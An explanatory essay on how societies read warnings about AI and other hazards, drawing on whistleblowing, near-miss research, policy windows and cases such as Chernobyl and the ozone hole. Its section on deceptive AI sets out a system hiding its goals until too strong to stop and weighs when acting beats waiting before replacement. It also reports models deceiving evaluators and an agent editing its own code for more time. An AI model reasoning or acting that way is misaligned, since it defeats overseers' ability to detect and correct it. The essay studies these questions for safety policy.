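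False alarms probably do some damage, but far less than the total loss of trust in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. That makes sense when the precaution takes little effort. Spending half an hour in a basement is worthwhile even if only one warning in four is right. Halting work on a technology may delay it by years and cost a great deal of money, so people may forgive fewer mistakes. Warnings about a technology also seldom have an end time, so the person who gives one can keep saying that the danger is still coming, and critics can call it a false alarm at any point.

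### Speaking up inside a company

Companies face a version of the engineer's problem. Mengesha (2026) argues in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that an AI company bears the full cost of slowing down or keeping emergency capacity in reserve, while the benefits are spread across society. A company that reacts to a false alarm also loses credibility and comes under pressure to relax its standards. Companies therefore have reason to keep their plans vague, which leaves managers free to decide later.

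An employee who goes public can lose her job and her savings even if she is right. Suppose her employer penalizes her 30 points for any public warning, and the credit for a correct one is still worth 20. More evidence will no longer persuade her to speak, since she would lose 10 points overall even if she were certain of the danger.

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Kokotajlo, who had worked at the company before he co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign. He thought this would cost him about 85% of his family's wealth. After the story came out, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested shares and released most former employees from the terms. Secret agreements make it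 especially hard to judge how worried a company's staff are, because outsiders who don't know about the agreements can't allow for them and will probably assume that people who stay silent are content.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of their handling of risks, to set up a way to report concerns anonymously to boards, regulators and independent experts, and not to retaliate against people who go public after other channels have failed. All four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names.

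California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. The act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If a punished employee shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove it would have taken the same action without the report.

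These protections are narrower than those the letter called for. They cover employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a problem outside her work may not qualify. They apply to reports to the authorities or to people in the company who can act, but not to interviews with journalists. No statute can make colleagues friendly or force another company to hire someone with a reputation for causing trouble. SB 53 removes some of the 30-point loss, but for many employees the remaining loss may still be more than 20 points.

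### Warnings that could be advertising

The head of an AI company has less to fear from an employer, but people have another reason to doubt their warnings. Calling a product dangerous implies that it is powerful, which may attract investors and customers. It may also encourage governments to adopt rules that only large companies can afford to follow. In February 2019 OpenAI announced a language model, GPT-2, and withheld the full version because people might misuse it. Some researchers called this a publicity stunt. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning may have been hype, but a cautious company that checked for harm and found none would have acted the same way.

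A warning is evidence of sincerity only to the extent that an insincere company would be less likely to give it. Suppose someone thinks a company is equally likely to be sincerely worried or merely promoting itself. If 90% of sincere companies and 80% of self-promoting ones would issue a public warning, hearing one raises the chance that the company is sincere only from 50% to 53%. If the company instead gives up a year of sales to study the danger, which 30% of sincere companies but only 3% of self-promoting ones would do, the chance rises from 50% to 91%.

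The best evidence that a company believes its own warning is therefore behaviour that would be foolish if it did not. The company might delay a profitable release, pay for outside tests and publish embarrassing results, or support a law that would hurt it more than its rivals. Mengesha suggests bonds that a company would forfeit if it declared a trigger and then failed to act when the trigger was met. A promise that lapses when a competitor goes ahead is weaker evidence, though a sincere company might also make one if it thought holding back alone would achieve nothing. Internal documents would also help, especially if they showed executives privately laughing at the dangers they described in public, or worrying about dangers they never mentioned.

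There is mixed evidence about whether OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, is sincerely concerned about AI. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He had no model to sell at the time, although a warning can help to launch a company. In 2023 he called publicly for AI regulation while OpenAI, as *Time* magazine reported, lobbied to weaken parts of the European Union's AI Act that would have applied to it. The lobbying suggests that his general calls for regulation are weak evidence of his concern, but it doesn't prove that he was insincere, because someone could honestly fear superintelligence and also think a particular European rule was badly written.

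Staff who give up pay to speak are harder to accuse of advertising. This is one reason resignations attract attention, such as the one at Anthropic that *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (Huo, 2026) reports. Even so, a resignation is evidence only that someone is sincere, because people can sacrifice a great deal for a mistaken belief. Equally, a warning designed to impress investors can still be true.

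### When alarm pays

So far the person who speaks first has mostly lost by it. But many people voice alarming opinions with obvious enjoyment. Grace thinks this is because fears often become signs of group membership. She imagines a political camp, the yellows, whose members worry that there are too many frogs. Their opponents, the greens, would be embarrassed to mention the frogs, while yellows are embarrassed if they stay silent or sound too calm. Grace thinks climate change works a little like this, and that someone who thinks it will probably not be that bad and should not be the top priority now risks looking like a bad person.

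The engineer's incentives are very different in such a camp. Suppose her friends give her 3 points of approval for voicing the shared fear, even if it turns out to be baseless, and take away 2 points if she stays quiet. Her best choice is now to sound the alarm, however unlikely she thinks the danger is. An outsider who knows this learns almost nothing from her alarm. He would learn more if a yellow admitted that the frogs were probably harmless, or if a green began to worry about them.

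Something similar can happen among people who work on AI risk. Someone who has built a career and friendships around the danger has a lot to lose by deciding that it is small, and someone whose friends all work at AI start-ups may have as much to lose by deciding that it is large. In both cases the pressure comes from friends and colleagues, whatever the wider public thinks.

Sceptics have long accused climate scientists of exaggerating to win funding and attention. Brysse and colleagues note that critics often quote the climatologist Stephen Schneider as saying that scientists "have to offer up scary scenarios". In the full passage, Schneider was describing a conflict between telling the whole truth and getting the public's attention, and he hoped that scientists could be both honest and effective. The incentive he described is real, but climate scientists' forecasts were mostly accurate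 or too low, which suggests that the profession has not given in to it. Hansen allows that drawing attention to global warming may have brought money into the field, but he is sure that it did not help individuals like Mercer. An alarm can therefore benefit a research field while harming the person who raised it.

Political camps can help a warning spread, because a worried person who joins one gains allies as well as critics. Grace lists politicisation among the ways to overcome people's reluctance to act, though she expects it to be messy and to make it harder for everyone to agree in the end. For example, if fear of frogs becomes associated with one camp, the yellows, then a member of the rival greens who finds too many frogs in his garden has to sound like a yellow to say so.

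## What makes people read an event as a warning

In February 2023 Microsoft's new Bing chatbot, whose persona became known as Sydney, threatened some of its users. One observer, who wrote *Bing chat is the AI fire alarm*, was so alarmed that he or she volunteered to panic while everyone else stayed calm, having no status to lose. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Bing, treated the threats as a bug to patch. In *What Is an ‘AI Warning Shot’?*, the essayist Gwern argues that calling something a warning shot is a conclusion rather than an observation, so people who see the same event can disagree about whether it was one.

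In Gwern's sense, a warning shot does no harm. If soldiers at a checkpoint kill the people in a car, nobody calls the fatal shots warning shots. A sceptic can therefore always answer that nothing bad happened. People have said this about the nuclear near misses of the Cold War, because no city has suffered a nuclear attack since 1945. An early attempt by an AI system to threaten or deceive someone will probably also look clumsy, or even funny, like a small child threatening to kill an adult. Adults can laugh at the child because nearly all children grow up to be decent people, but nobody has comparable grounds for confidence about AI systems.

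Suppose Ann and Ben each think there is a 10% chance that chatbots like Sydney will become dangerous as they improve. Ann thinks threats like Sydney's are four times as likely if that is true as if it is false. Ben thinks they are equally likely either way, because a chatbot trained on human writing will sometimes imitate an angry person. After they read the same transcript, Ann's estimate rises to about 31% and Ben's stays at 10%. More transcripts like it would widen the gap, unless their views on why chatbots make threats changed.

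Gwern also calls the usual idea of a warning shot circular, because people in effect promise to be convinced of a risk by an event that convinces them of it. This is a fair complaint about people who say they are waiting for a warning shot but can't describe one. But an event can be strong evidence of danger even if nobody accepts it, so the complaint doesn't show that all readings are equally good.

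The "fixed bug" reading is sometimes correct, too. A useful test is whether the engineers found the cause. In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of the 1967 Apollo 1 fire, which killed three astronauts. NASA traced the fire to a probable cause, a damaged wire near a leaking coolant line, and six of the seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. They say AI companies usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without learning exactly what produced it. Gwern notes that personas like Sydney later appeared in other companies' models. But he thinks those models probably learned the persona from articles and screenshots about Sydney, so their behaviour is weak evidence that the original fault remained.

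### What people do after a near miss

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley (2008) had students, NASA employees and contractors rate a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a failure or a near miss, in which only luck prevented a disaster. Participants rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success. In another experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed everyone the same failure data but told only one group about earlier near misses. That group felt safer and was more likely to choose the riskier option.

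Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) also found that people who had learned of a near miss bought less flood insurance and, in a second experiment, were less willing to evacuate for a hurricane. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, specialists in risk and natural disasters made the same mistake as the general public, and some participants chose no insurance at all.

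The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. If a row of trees stops a mudslide just short of a house, the owner may conclude that the house is safe or that it was nearly destroyed. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested both interpretations in decisions about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risks afterwards, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions than the first group.

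Even an alarming account of a near miss has limited use as a warning. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) points out that people who hear such an account take about as many precautions as people who have heard of no near miss at all. It cancels the false reassurance that a near miss can give but adds little further caution. Sandman makes an exception for very vivid events such as the Three Mile Island accident, which frightened the public even though the nuclear industry took it as proof of how safe its reactors were.

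Dillon suggests in *Close encounters* that near misses mainly change how dangerous a hazard feels, not how likely people think it is. If so, repeating the odds will do little to undo the reassurance a near miss can give. Later work by the same researchers found that people who read about a near miss without visible damage also felt more optimistic, although their general willingness to take risks did not change.

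The experiments used hypothetical decisions, and evidence from real storms is less clear. de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, interviewed 871 people in flood-prone parts of Florida over five days in 2019, while forecasters expected the hurricane to hit. It never made landfall there. A few months later, the researchers surveyed 255 of the same people again and found them less worried about flooding. The drop doesn't show that the near miss reassured them, because almost anyone would worry more with a hurricane on the way than on an ordinary day months later. Only 12% of those contacted for the first survey took part, and they were older and better educated than the coastal population.

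Dillon also mentions an earlier study of two 1996 hurricanes. Many people in South Carolina evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the unnecessary evacuation had only a minor influence on whether they left again.

### When reassurance is reasonable

Sandman thinks ordinary people and safety professionals disagree about near misses partly because they know different things. Suppose a safety manager knows from years of records that one dangerous slip in 20 ends in an accident. Ten harmless slips don't change her estimate of that rate. If the number of slips rises from 20 to 40 a year, she expects two accidents instead of one, so she takes each extra slip as a bad sign.

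Suppose a new worker has no idea what share of slips end in accidents. If he at first considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely, he will give the first slip a 50% chance of causing an accident. After ten harmless slips, he will sensibly lower his estimate for the next one to 1/12, or about 8%. If his manager then tries to warn him by describing an eleventh harmless slip, she will lower his estimate a little further.

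With a new technology, nearly everyone is in the worker's position, because nobody has long records. The worker's reasoning also assumes that the rate stays the same. If each generation of the technology is more powerful than the last, ten harmless failures of earlier versions are weak evidence about the next one. Sandman gives the example of nurses, who often break infection-control rules without anyone falling ill and learn that they can usually get away with it. That lesson becomes deadly when the patient has Ebola, and it may be why two nurses in Dallas were infected in 2014.

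Tinsley observes that near misses precede most man-made disasters and that organisations often fail to learn from them. But investigators look for near misses after a disaster, and almost always find some. Sandman asks whether a tank that exploded had more near misses than the tanks that didn't. Without both counts, we can't tell whether near misses helped predict which tank would explode.

Research on airlines and spacecraft avoids some of this problem by following organisations over time. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined how US airlines learned from accidents and near misses. The airlines improved after their own accidents and those of other airlines. They improved after near misses only when the signs of major risk were obvious, according to The Daily Universe's *BYU study shows inspecting airline near misses could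 improve safety* (2016). Even so, Madsen thinks airlines pay more attention to near misses than any other industry.

BYU News' *What your company can learn from NASA's tragedies* (2014) describes Madsen's study of faults during two decades of unmanned NASA flights. Staff were more likely to report near misses when NASA's leaders emphasised safety over other goals or stressed the project's significance. An organisation under deadline pressure may therefore record fewer near misses while having more of them.

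### Eight criteria for an effective warning

The 2026 essay that favours halting work on more capable AI contains the most detailed checklist for such events. According to the essayists, a warning shot needs to be:

- likely, in that it will plausibly happen at all;
- timely, coming while people can still prevent the catastrophe;
- visceral enough to make an impression;
- sudden enough that society experiences a single moment;
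- unexpected, going well beyond what its audience had thought plausible;
- attributed to AI, whether or not AI was really responsible;
- followed by a backlash against AI development, not by enthusiasm for more of it;
- matched by an available response, meaning a well-formed policy with well-placed advocates.

Few events will meet every condition. If an event had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the eight, it would meet all of them only 17% of the time. That is probably too pessimistic, because the conditions overlap (a visceral event is often sudden) and some may not be essential. The essayists accept that society might recognize the danger without a sudden event, though they think this would be much harder.

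Holly Elmore, who founded the campaign group PauseAI US, has a shorter model with three conditions. The person must already know what information would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action, and the event must provide it. The person must recognise this quickly, and the event must point to an appropriate next step. Elmore gives the example of ChatGPT. She had studied the debate about whether machines could master human language, so she revised her expectations as soon as she saw ChatGPT hold a conversation. She left her job in another field and started PauseAI US within months.

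Elmore argues that whether people read an event as a warning depends mostly on what they already believe. To show what happens when people are unprepared, she imagines an AI system killing several thousand intensive-care patients because it decides that this would minimise cost and suffering. One hospital blames a power cut, another a faulty software update, and relatives of one victim suspect murder. By the time investigators find the true cause, much of the public has moved on. This story is invented, and ChatGPT is a single case in which hundreds of millions of other users did not start campaigning. Still, unlike the list of eight criteria, her model explains why one person sees a turning point where another sees a useful product.

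The two models seem to conflict over surprise, but the same event can fit both. The essayists think the event needs to exceed what people thought plausible, while Elmore thinks people need to know in advance what it would mean. An event meets both conditions if people already know what it would mean and are still shocked when it happens. Campaigners who spend years predicting a particular disaster teach people what it would mean, but also make it less surprising.

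### An AI-assisted pandemic

The essayists consider a pandemic caused with the help of AI plausible, because AI systems can already enable more people to develop dangerous pathogens. Such a pandemic would be visceral, sudden and unexpected. The first serious difficulty would be attributing it to AI. Scientists have not settled the origin of COVID-19, or even where the 1918 influenza began, and tracing a virus to a conversation with a chatbot would be harder still. A pathogen designed with AI might carry no sign that AI was involved.

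The company that provided the model could search its records, but it may keep only the conversations its software flagged as dangerous. Safeguards that failed to stop the misuse may have failed to flag it too. The company might also prefer to hide what it found. A careful attacker could spread the work over several accounts or use a model that nobody monitors.

Even proof that AI helped cause a pandemic might not turn people against AI. Companies have long promoted it as a way to find medicines, and doctors would probably use it to fight the outbreak, so governments could respond by funding more AI for pandemic defence. A severe pandemic could also leave governments too busy to regulate AI while barely slowing the companies that develop it.

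### An AI-assisted attack on infrastructure

Cyberattacks on infrastructure have already happened without much help from AI. In 2015, attackers cut off power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours. In 2021, criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the south-eastern United States, and the company shut the pipeline down. The pipeline attack caused no physical damage, but Americans remember it far better because it led to queues and panic buying at petrol stations. The essayists infer that an attack makes an impression when it disrupts everyday life, even if the method is simple.

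It is also easier to attribute a cyberattack to AI than a pandemic. After someone breached nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026, the speed at which the attacker's code changed showed that an AI system was writing it. But cyberattacks are less likely to seem sudden or surprising. They may become more frequent and severe so gradually that no single one stands out, and people have heard warnings about them for years. An attack would have to do exceptional damage, or involve an unexpectedly capable AI system, to change many minds.

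The largest obstacle is again the backlash. When Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that attackers had used its model Claude to carry out most of a hacking campaign, it argued that the same abilities made Claude crucial for defence. Other companies would probably say the same. If a foreign government were behind the attack, the public might direct its anger at that government and demand that its own side build better AI. The essayists think this argument could fail if the disruption lasted long enough for people to doubt that AI was much use for defence.

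### How much the grades rest on evidence

The essayists grade each kind of event as a pass, a fail or uncertain. Their assessments of likelihood and attribution have the best support, because they can point to past cyberattacks, to what current models can do, and to pandemics whose origins remain disputed. Their view of what makes an attack visceral comes from comparing a few cases, which also differed in country and in how long the disruption lasted.

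Whether an event would be timely depends on when dangerous AI will arrive, and whether it would seem unexpected depends on what people believe at the time, so both grades are largely judgement. The prediction of no backlash is also a judgement, and the pessimistic conclusion depends heavily on that prediction. The essayists don't grade whether a response would be available, because they think this depends little on the particular event.

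The choice of events also matters. The essay covers pandemics, cyberattacks and several military uses of AI, and in nearly all of them people can blame a human who is using AI for his own purposes. The essay also lists other possibilities without grading them, including mass unemployment and an AI system that escapes human control, and AI would be much easier to blame for these. The conclusion that there may be no warning shot that leads to an appropriate response is a reasonable caution, but it does not follow from failures in the cases the essay examines.

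They also assume that people will receive roughly the same account of what happened. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* questions this, arguing that algorithms now show political groups different versions of reality. An event could then alarm every group without producing common knowledge, because each group would be alarmed about something different.

### How small events change what counts as normal

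Habituation is one reason a series of warnings can have less effect than a single one. Each event becomes part of what people regard as normal, and they judge the next event by that standard.

Suppose people become alarmed only when an event is at least 50% worse than the worst they have seen. If each event is 30% worse than the last, none of them will cause alarm, even though after ten such steps the events are almost 14 times as severe as the first. An event only 1.5 times as severe as the first would have alarmed the same people if it had come second.

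Military robots may be following this course. Drones were dropping tear gas on crowds by 2018, and in April 2026 Ukrainian forces captured a position using only unmanned machines. A film audience would once have seen either event as a dramatic threshold, but the essayists note that news media mostly covered the robotic assaults as defence-industry news.

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a more specific process in *The Lemoine Effect*, another page of their online supplement. They named it after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the company's LaMDA chatbot was sentient. In their account, the most easily alarmed person raises each concern about AI too early, and others rightly dismiss it as overblown for the technology of the day. When the technology improves, the concern is hard to raise again because everyone remembers it as foolish. Yudkowsky and Soares compare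 this to crossing a dull reddish-brown line before the bright red one, and then getting used to each slightly redder shade.

Here the topic itself loses credibility, so even a new speaker with better evidence has to overcome the old joke. This differs from the fear of crying wolf, in which forecasters lose credibility through their own mistakes.

Gwern compares the process to the "normalization of deviance" that investigators find behind many industrial accidents. Workers notice a fault, nothing happens, and they have work to finish, so they come to accept it. An accident happens when several such faults coincide. Madsen recommends that airlines look for events they once considered unacceptable but now accept because they see them so often. This requires a written standard from before people got used to the problem, because their sense of what is normal has since shifted.

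Habituation is hard to tell from learning. If the same harmless event keeps recurring, people ought to worry about it less. Their mistake is to keep relying on a judgement that was right about an earlier version when the events are getting worse or the technology behind them is becoming more capable. A series of small events can also add to concern, as Grace expects, if people remember them together. People who compare this year's AI incidents with those of five years ago will see a large change that they would miss if they compared them with last month's.

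### Whether a deceptive AI would give a warning

People may misread a warning, but some researchers think the most dangerous kind of AI system would not give one. Yudkowsky and Soares write, "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." Suppose a system has a goal that its developers would reject, and understands that they will retrain it or shut it down if they find out. It would do better to behave well until it is too strong for anyone to stop. Until then, it would look the same as a system with no such goal, and the first visible sign of trouble would be a successful attempt to achieve that goal.

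The usual reply is that less capable systems will come first, and that they may be able to form a harmful plan before they can hide it well or judge whether it will work. With many systems in use, the most reckless one is likely to act first. If 20 systems each had an independent 10% chance of acting too early, the chance that at least one did would be 88%. But thousands of copies of the same model would probably all make the same judgement, so they might provide little more warning than one system.

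A deceptive system that waits to act also risks being replaced first. Suppose it would have a 30% chance of success if it acted now and a 90% chance if it waited two years, but there is an 80% chance that its developers will replace it before then. Waiting gives it only a 0.2 × 0.9 = 18% chance of success, so it does better to act now, and it will fail 70% of the time. If the chance of replacement is only 20%, waiting gives it a 72% chance of success, so it does better to wait, and nobody gets a warning. The argument that a deceptive system would wait is therefore strongest for systems that expect to last, or that can make sure their successors share their goals.

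People in this dispute often have different events in mind. In an online exchange from around 2020, one AI safety researcher expected no warning shot for deception, meaning a deployed system that causes obvious harm while trying to avoid detection. Another roughly estimated a 95% chance of deception that causes minor damage and embarrassment, a 90% chance of conduct comparable to a crime, a 60% chance of major damage that would be huge news, and a 20% chance of a system trying and failing to take over the world.

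He assumed that AI would improve without a sudden jump, and that nobody would have solved the problem before systems could do that much damage. His numbers were informal guesses, but they show that someone can confidently expect warnings and still doubt that a failed takeover will be one of them. The main weakness of the reply is that even a 95% chance of minor incidents is not very reassuring if people treat those incidents as bugs.

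Less capable AI systems have already misbehaved visibly, which supports the prediction that weaker systems will fail visibly first. AI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In earlier tests, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude deceived the researchers examining them, and Sakana AI's "AI Scientist" tried to change its own code to get more time for a task. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that people once expected such behaviour to alarm the world, and that it did not. They also acknowledge that nobody knows whether the systems were really scheming or only playing the part of a rogue AI.

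Developers' response to each failure could determine whether later systems show warning signs. If they find out why a system deceived them and remove the cause, early failures make later systems safer. If they only train the system until they stop catching it, they may remove the clumsy deception and leave any that is good enough to escape notice. Visible failures would become less common in both cases, so a decline would not by itself show that the danger had passed.

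## When disasters and discoveries have led to new rules

A society can recognise a warning without changing its rules. The San Francisco earthquake and fire of 1906 killed about 3,000 people, and the city's boosters responded by playing down the danger of earthquakes. The 1933 Long Beach earthquake killed about 120, but within a month California had passed the Field Act, which required stronger school buildings. In *The Politics of Natural and Unnatural Hazards*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland (2005) lists 16 laws, studies and programmes that followed earthquakes, the earliest from 1933.

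### Policy windows

One difference is that a remedy was available by 1933. After a 1925 earthquake in Santa Barbara, people there had recognised that building codes needed to allow for shaking.

John Kingdon, another political scientist, made this kind of preparation part of a general theory in 1984. In his account, problems compete for officials' attention, experts work out solutions, and politics shifts with elections, interest groups and the national mood, all more or less separately. A policy window is a short period when a recognised problem, a ready solution and political will coincide. Kingdon's "policy entrepreneurs" keep a proposal ready and promote it when a window opens. He thought problems often need a push to get noticed, which can be a disaster, a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience.

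Suppose each of the three is in place 30% of the time, independently of the others, so that all three coincide 2.7% of the time. A disaster that makes everyone recognise the problem raises this to 9%, so most disasters would still change nothing. If somebody has also prepared a workable solution, the figure rises to 30%. Preparation therefore multiplies the chance by as much as the disaster does, and people can prepare before a disaster happens.

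### What makes an event focus attention

Kingdon called events that draw attention to a problem "focusing events", but he defined them loosely. Birkland made the idea precise enough to measure. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) explain in *During Disaster* that a focusing event, by his definition, is sudden and fairly rare, and does harm or suggests that harm could follow. The harm falls on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public learn of the event at almost the same time. Birkland calls these events "potential" focusing events because nobody can tell beforehand how much attention one will get.

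Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He tried to explain how much attention each disaster received by looking at its deaths and damage, the number of people affected, the news coverage, the groups that spoke up and whether they criticised existing policy. This model fitted earthquakes better than hurricanes. When witnesses in Congress discussed earthquakes in general, they talked mostly about the national programme for reducing earthquake damage, but when they discussed hurricanes, they talked mostly about relief for victims, even when no particular storm had prompted the hearing.

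Birkland found only one hurricane, Andrew in 1992, that had influenced state law as much as the major earthquakes had. He offers several reasons. Earthquakes have a large profession of engineers and seismologists who want better rules, while the equivalent profession for hurricanes was much smaller. People dread earthquakes because they come without warning, while hurricanes give people time to leave. California has had many large earthquakes, but hurricane damage is spread over many states. Engineers can strengthen buildings against shaking, whereas reducing hurricane damage often means telling people where they can't build. These reasons are plausible, but two hazards are too few to show how much each reason matters.

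Harm at home was not always necessary. Birkland attributes two Californian laws of 1986 to the earthquake that struck Mexico City the year before.

Public attention doesn't always lead to a new law. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most focusing events change which issues dominate debate in their field, and that interest groups often try to expand or contain the debate afterwards. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of 1989 broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. School shootings in the United States get enormous attention but rarely lead to new laws, partly because rival groups put forward many competing accounts of the problem.

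COVID-19 fits Birkland's definition badly. DeLeo and colleagues note that it was harmful and rare, but it spread over weeks, affected the whole world and was known to health officials before most of the public had heard of it. It still dominated politics. They compared outbreaks since 1995 with the number of times members of Congress mentioned emerging diseases. By their figures, an extra 1.7 million COVID-19 cases in a quarter was associated with about 70% more entries in the Congressional Record, and an extra eight human cases of avian flu with about 32% more. (The usual interpretation of their statistical model gives roughly 100% and 37%.) Eight cases abroad therefore had at least a third of the effect of 1.7 million, presumably because people feared what avian flu might become.

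Most of this evidence comes from disasters that researchers picked because they were interesting. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) instead covered 85 countries, regardless of what disasters they had experienced. Governments had graded their own progress on 22 activities for reducing disaster risk, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers compared natural disasters in 2007–2011 with the change in these grades by 2011–2015. Countries that had more frequent or severe disasters than usual for them improved no more than the others, and if anything slightly less. Chile and Japan both had far more disaster deaths than their long-term averages, but Chile's grade rose by 0.85 points while Japan's hardly changed.

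The result is evidence against the idea that disasters reliably produce reform, but it is weaker evidence that they never do. A government that has just handled a disaster badly may grade itself more harshly, which would hide real improvements. Some reforms also take longer than four years, and an average over 85 countries can hide a few large changes.

### Six cases

Six cases make it possible to compare responses to technological and biological dangers in more detail.

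| Case | Harm | How people learned of it | Cause | Was a response ready? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | Too small to measure | Intense news coverage, evacuation | Clear | Yes, within the US | Stricter US rules, no treaty |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | About 30 early deaths, perhaps thousands of later cancer deaths | Fallout across Europe | Clear | Yes, for notification and aid | Two conventions in five months |
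| Fukushima, 2011 | Perhaps 130 later cancer deaths from radiation | Televised explosions | Clear | Partly | Non-binding international plan, reactor closures in Japan and Germany |
| Ozone hole, 1985 | No visible casualties | Scientific paper, then satellite images | Suspected, confirmed later | Partly | Montreal Protocol in just over two years |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | None | Open letter from scientists | No accident to explain | Yes | US research rules in 1976 |
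| COVID-19, from 2019 | Millions of deaths | Disruption of daily life | Disputed | Partly | Emergency laws at once, a limited treaty in 2025 |

The amount of harm is a poor predictor of how quickly governments agree on rules or how well those rules work. COVID-19 killed far more people than the other five combined, yet its treaty took the longest and has no means of enforcement. The ozone treaty is probably the most successful environmental agreement in history, though nobody could identify anyone the ozone hole had killed. Governments acted on forecasts of harm. AI Impacts rates the harm from ozone loss as significant based on a similar forecast, which projected that a 10% thinner ozone layer would cause an extra 300,000 mild skin cancers and 4,500 melanomas.

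**Three nuclear accidents.** At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, a reactor partly melted down but released very little radiation. Officials contradicted each other, and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident, had come out 12 days before. AI Impacts notes that regulation was already getting stricter and companies had cancelled many planned plants before the accident, which is often blamed for the decline of nuclear power in the United States. Other countries sent observers and reviewed their own reactors, but saw the accident as an American problem that Americans could fix.

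The Chernobyl disaster showed that countries needed shared rules for reporting and responding to nuclear accidents. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant detected the fallout two days later. On 26 September, governments adopted two conventions, one requiring states to give early notice of a nuclear accident and the other arranging for them to help each other. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already had members from both sides of the Cold War and staff who could draft a treaty. It had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985.

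Governments acted impressively fast, but neither convention made reactors safer. Governments had agreed only on what to do after another accident, which required little of them. They did not adopt a binding convention on the safety of the plants themselves until 1994.

Fukushima received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members agreed only on a voluntary action plan, partly because the earlier conventions already existed. Counting new treaties therefore understates the response. The strongest reactions were national. Japan shut down all its reactors and later restarted some, and Germany decided to close all its own.

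**The ozone layer.** In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, but manufacturers resisted wider limits for years. Governments signed the Vienna Convention in March 1985, and British scientists announced the discovery of the ozone hole that May. AI Impacts lists both the convention and the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as results of the discovery, but it can't be right about the convention, which came first.

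The discovery probably helped to produce the much stronger Montreal Protocol, but much else already favored a treaty by then. The United Nations Environment Programme had spent years on negotiations, and its head, Mostafa Tolba, brokered the compromises. The Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, supported a strong treaty after officials such as Secretary of State George Shultz accepted the science. In 1986 DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, dropped its opposition to international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Governments first promised to halve their use of CFCs and later agreed to phase them out completely. The world has since cut its use of ozone-destroying substances by 98% from 1990 levels.

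**Recombinant DNA.** In 1974 a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments that combined genes from different species. They feared, for example, that a common gut bacterium might acquire genes from a virus that causes tumours. About 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this agreement into rules for the research it funded.

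Nobody had been hurt and no single shock had prompted the pause, but it was unusually easy to arrange. Few laboratories did the experiments, one agency funded much of the American work, and hardly any companies depended on it yet. The scientists also left biological weapons and most ethical questions out of their discussions. The NIH began to relax the rules within a few years, when the feared accidents had not happened.

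**COVID-19.** Governments had revised the International Health Regulations to require more reporting after SARS spread to many countries in 2003. Congress passed 11 laws on COVID-19 between March and August 2020, including a $2 trillion relief package. DeLeo and colleagues found that all of them were meant to help people cope with the pandemic, and that none changed institutions to prevent another one. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in May 2025. The United States did not join, and the treaty left the rules on sharing dangerous pathogens to later talks.

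### Five conditions for an international agreement

Five conditions might explain why Chernobyl and the ozone hole led to treaties so much faster than the other events did:

- an institution that can bring countries together and draft an agreement;
- clear evidence of what caused the harm;
- harm that crosses borders;
- governments whose interests point the same way;
- a solution that is ready to use.

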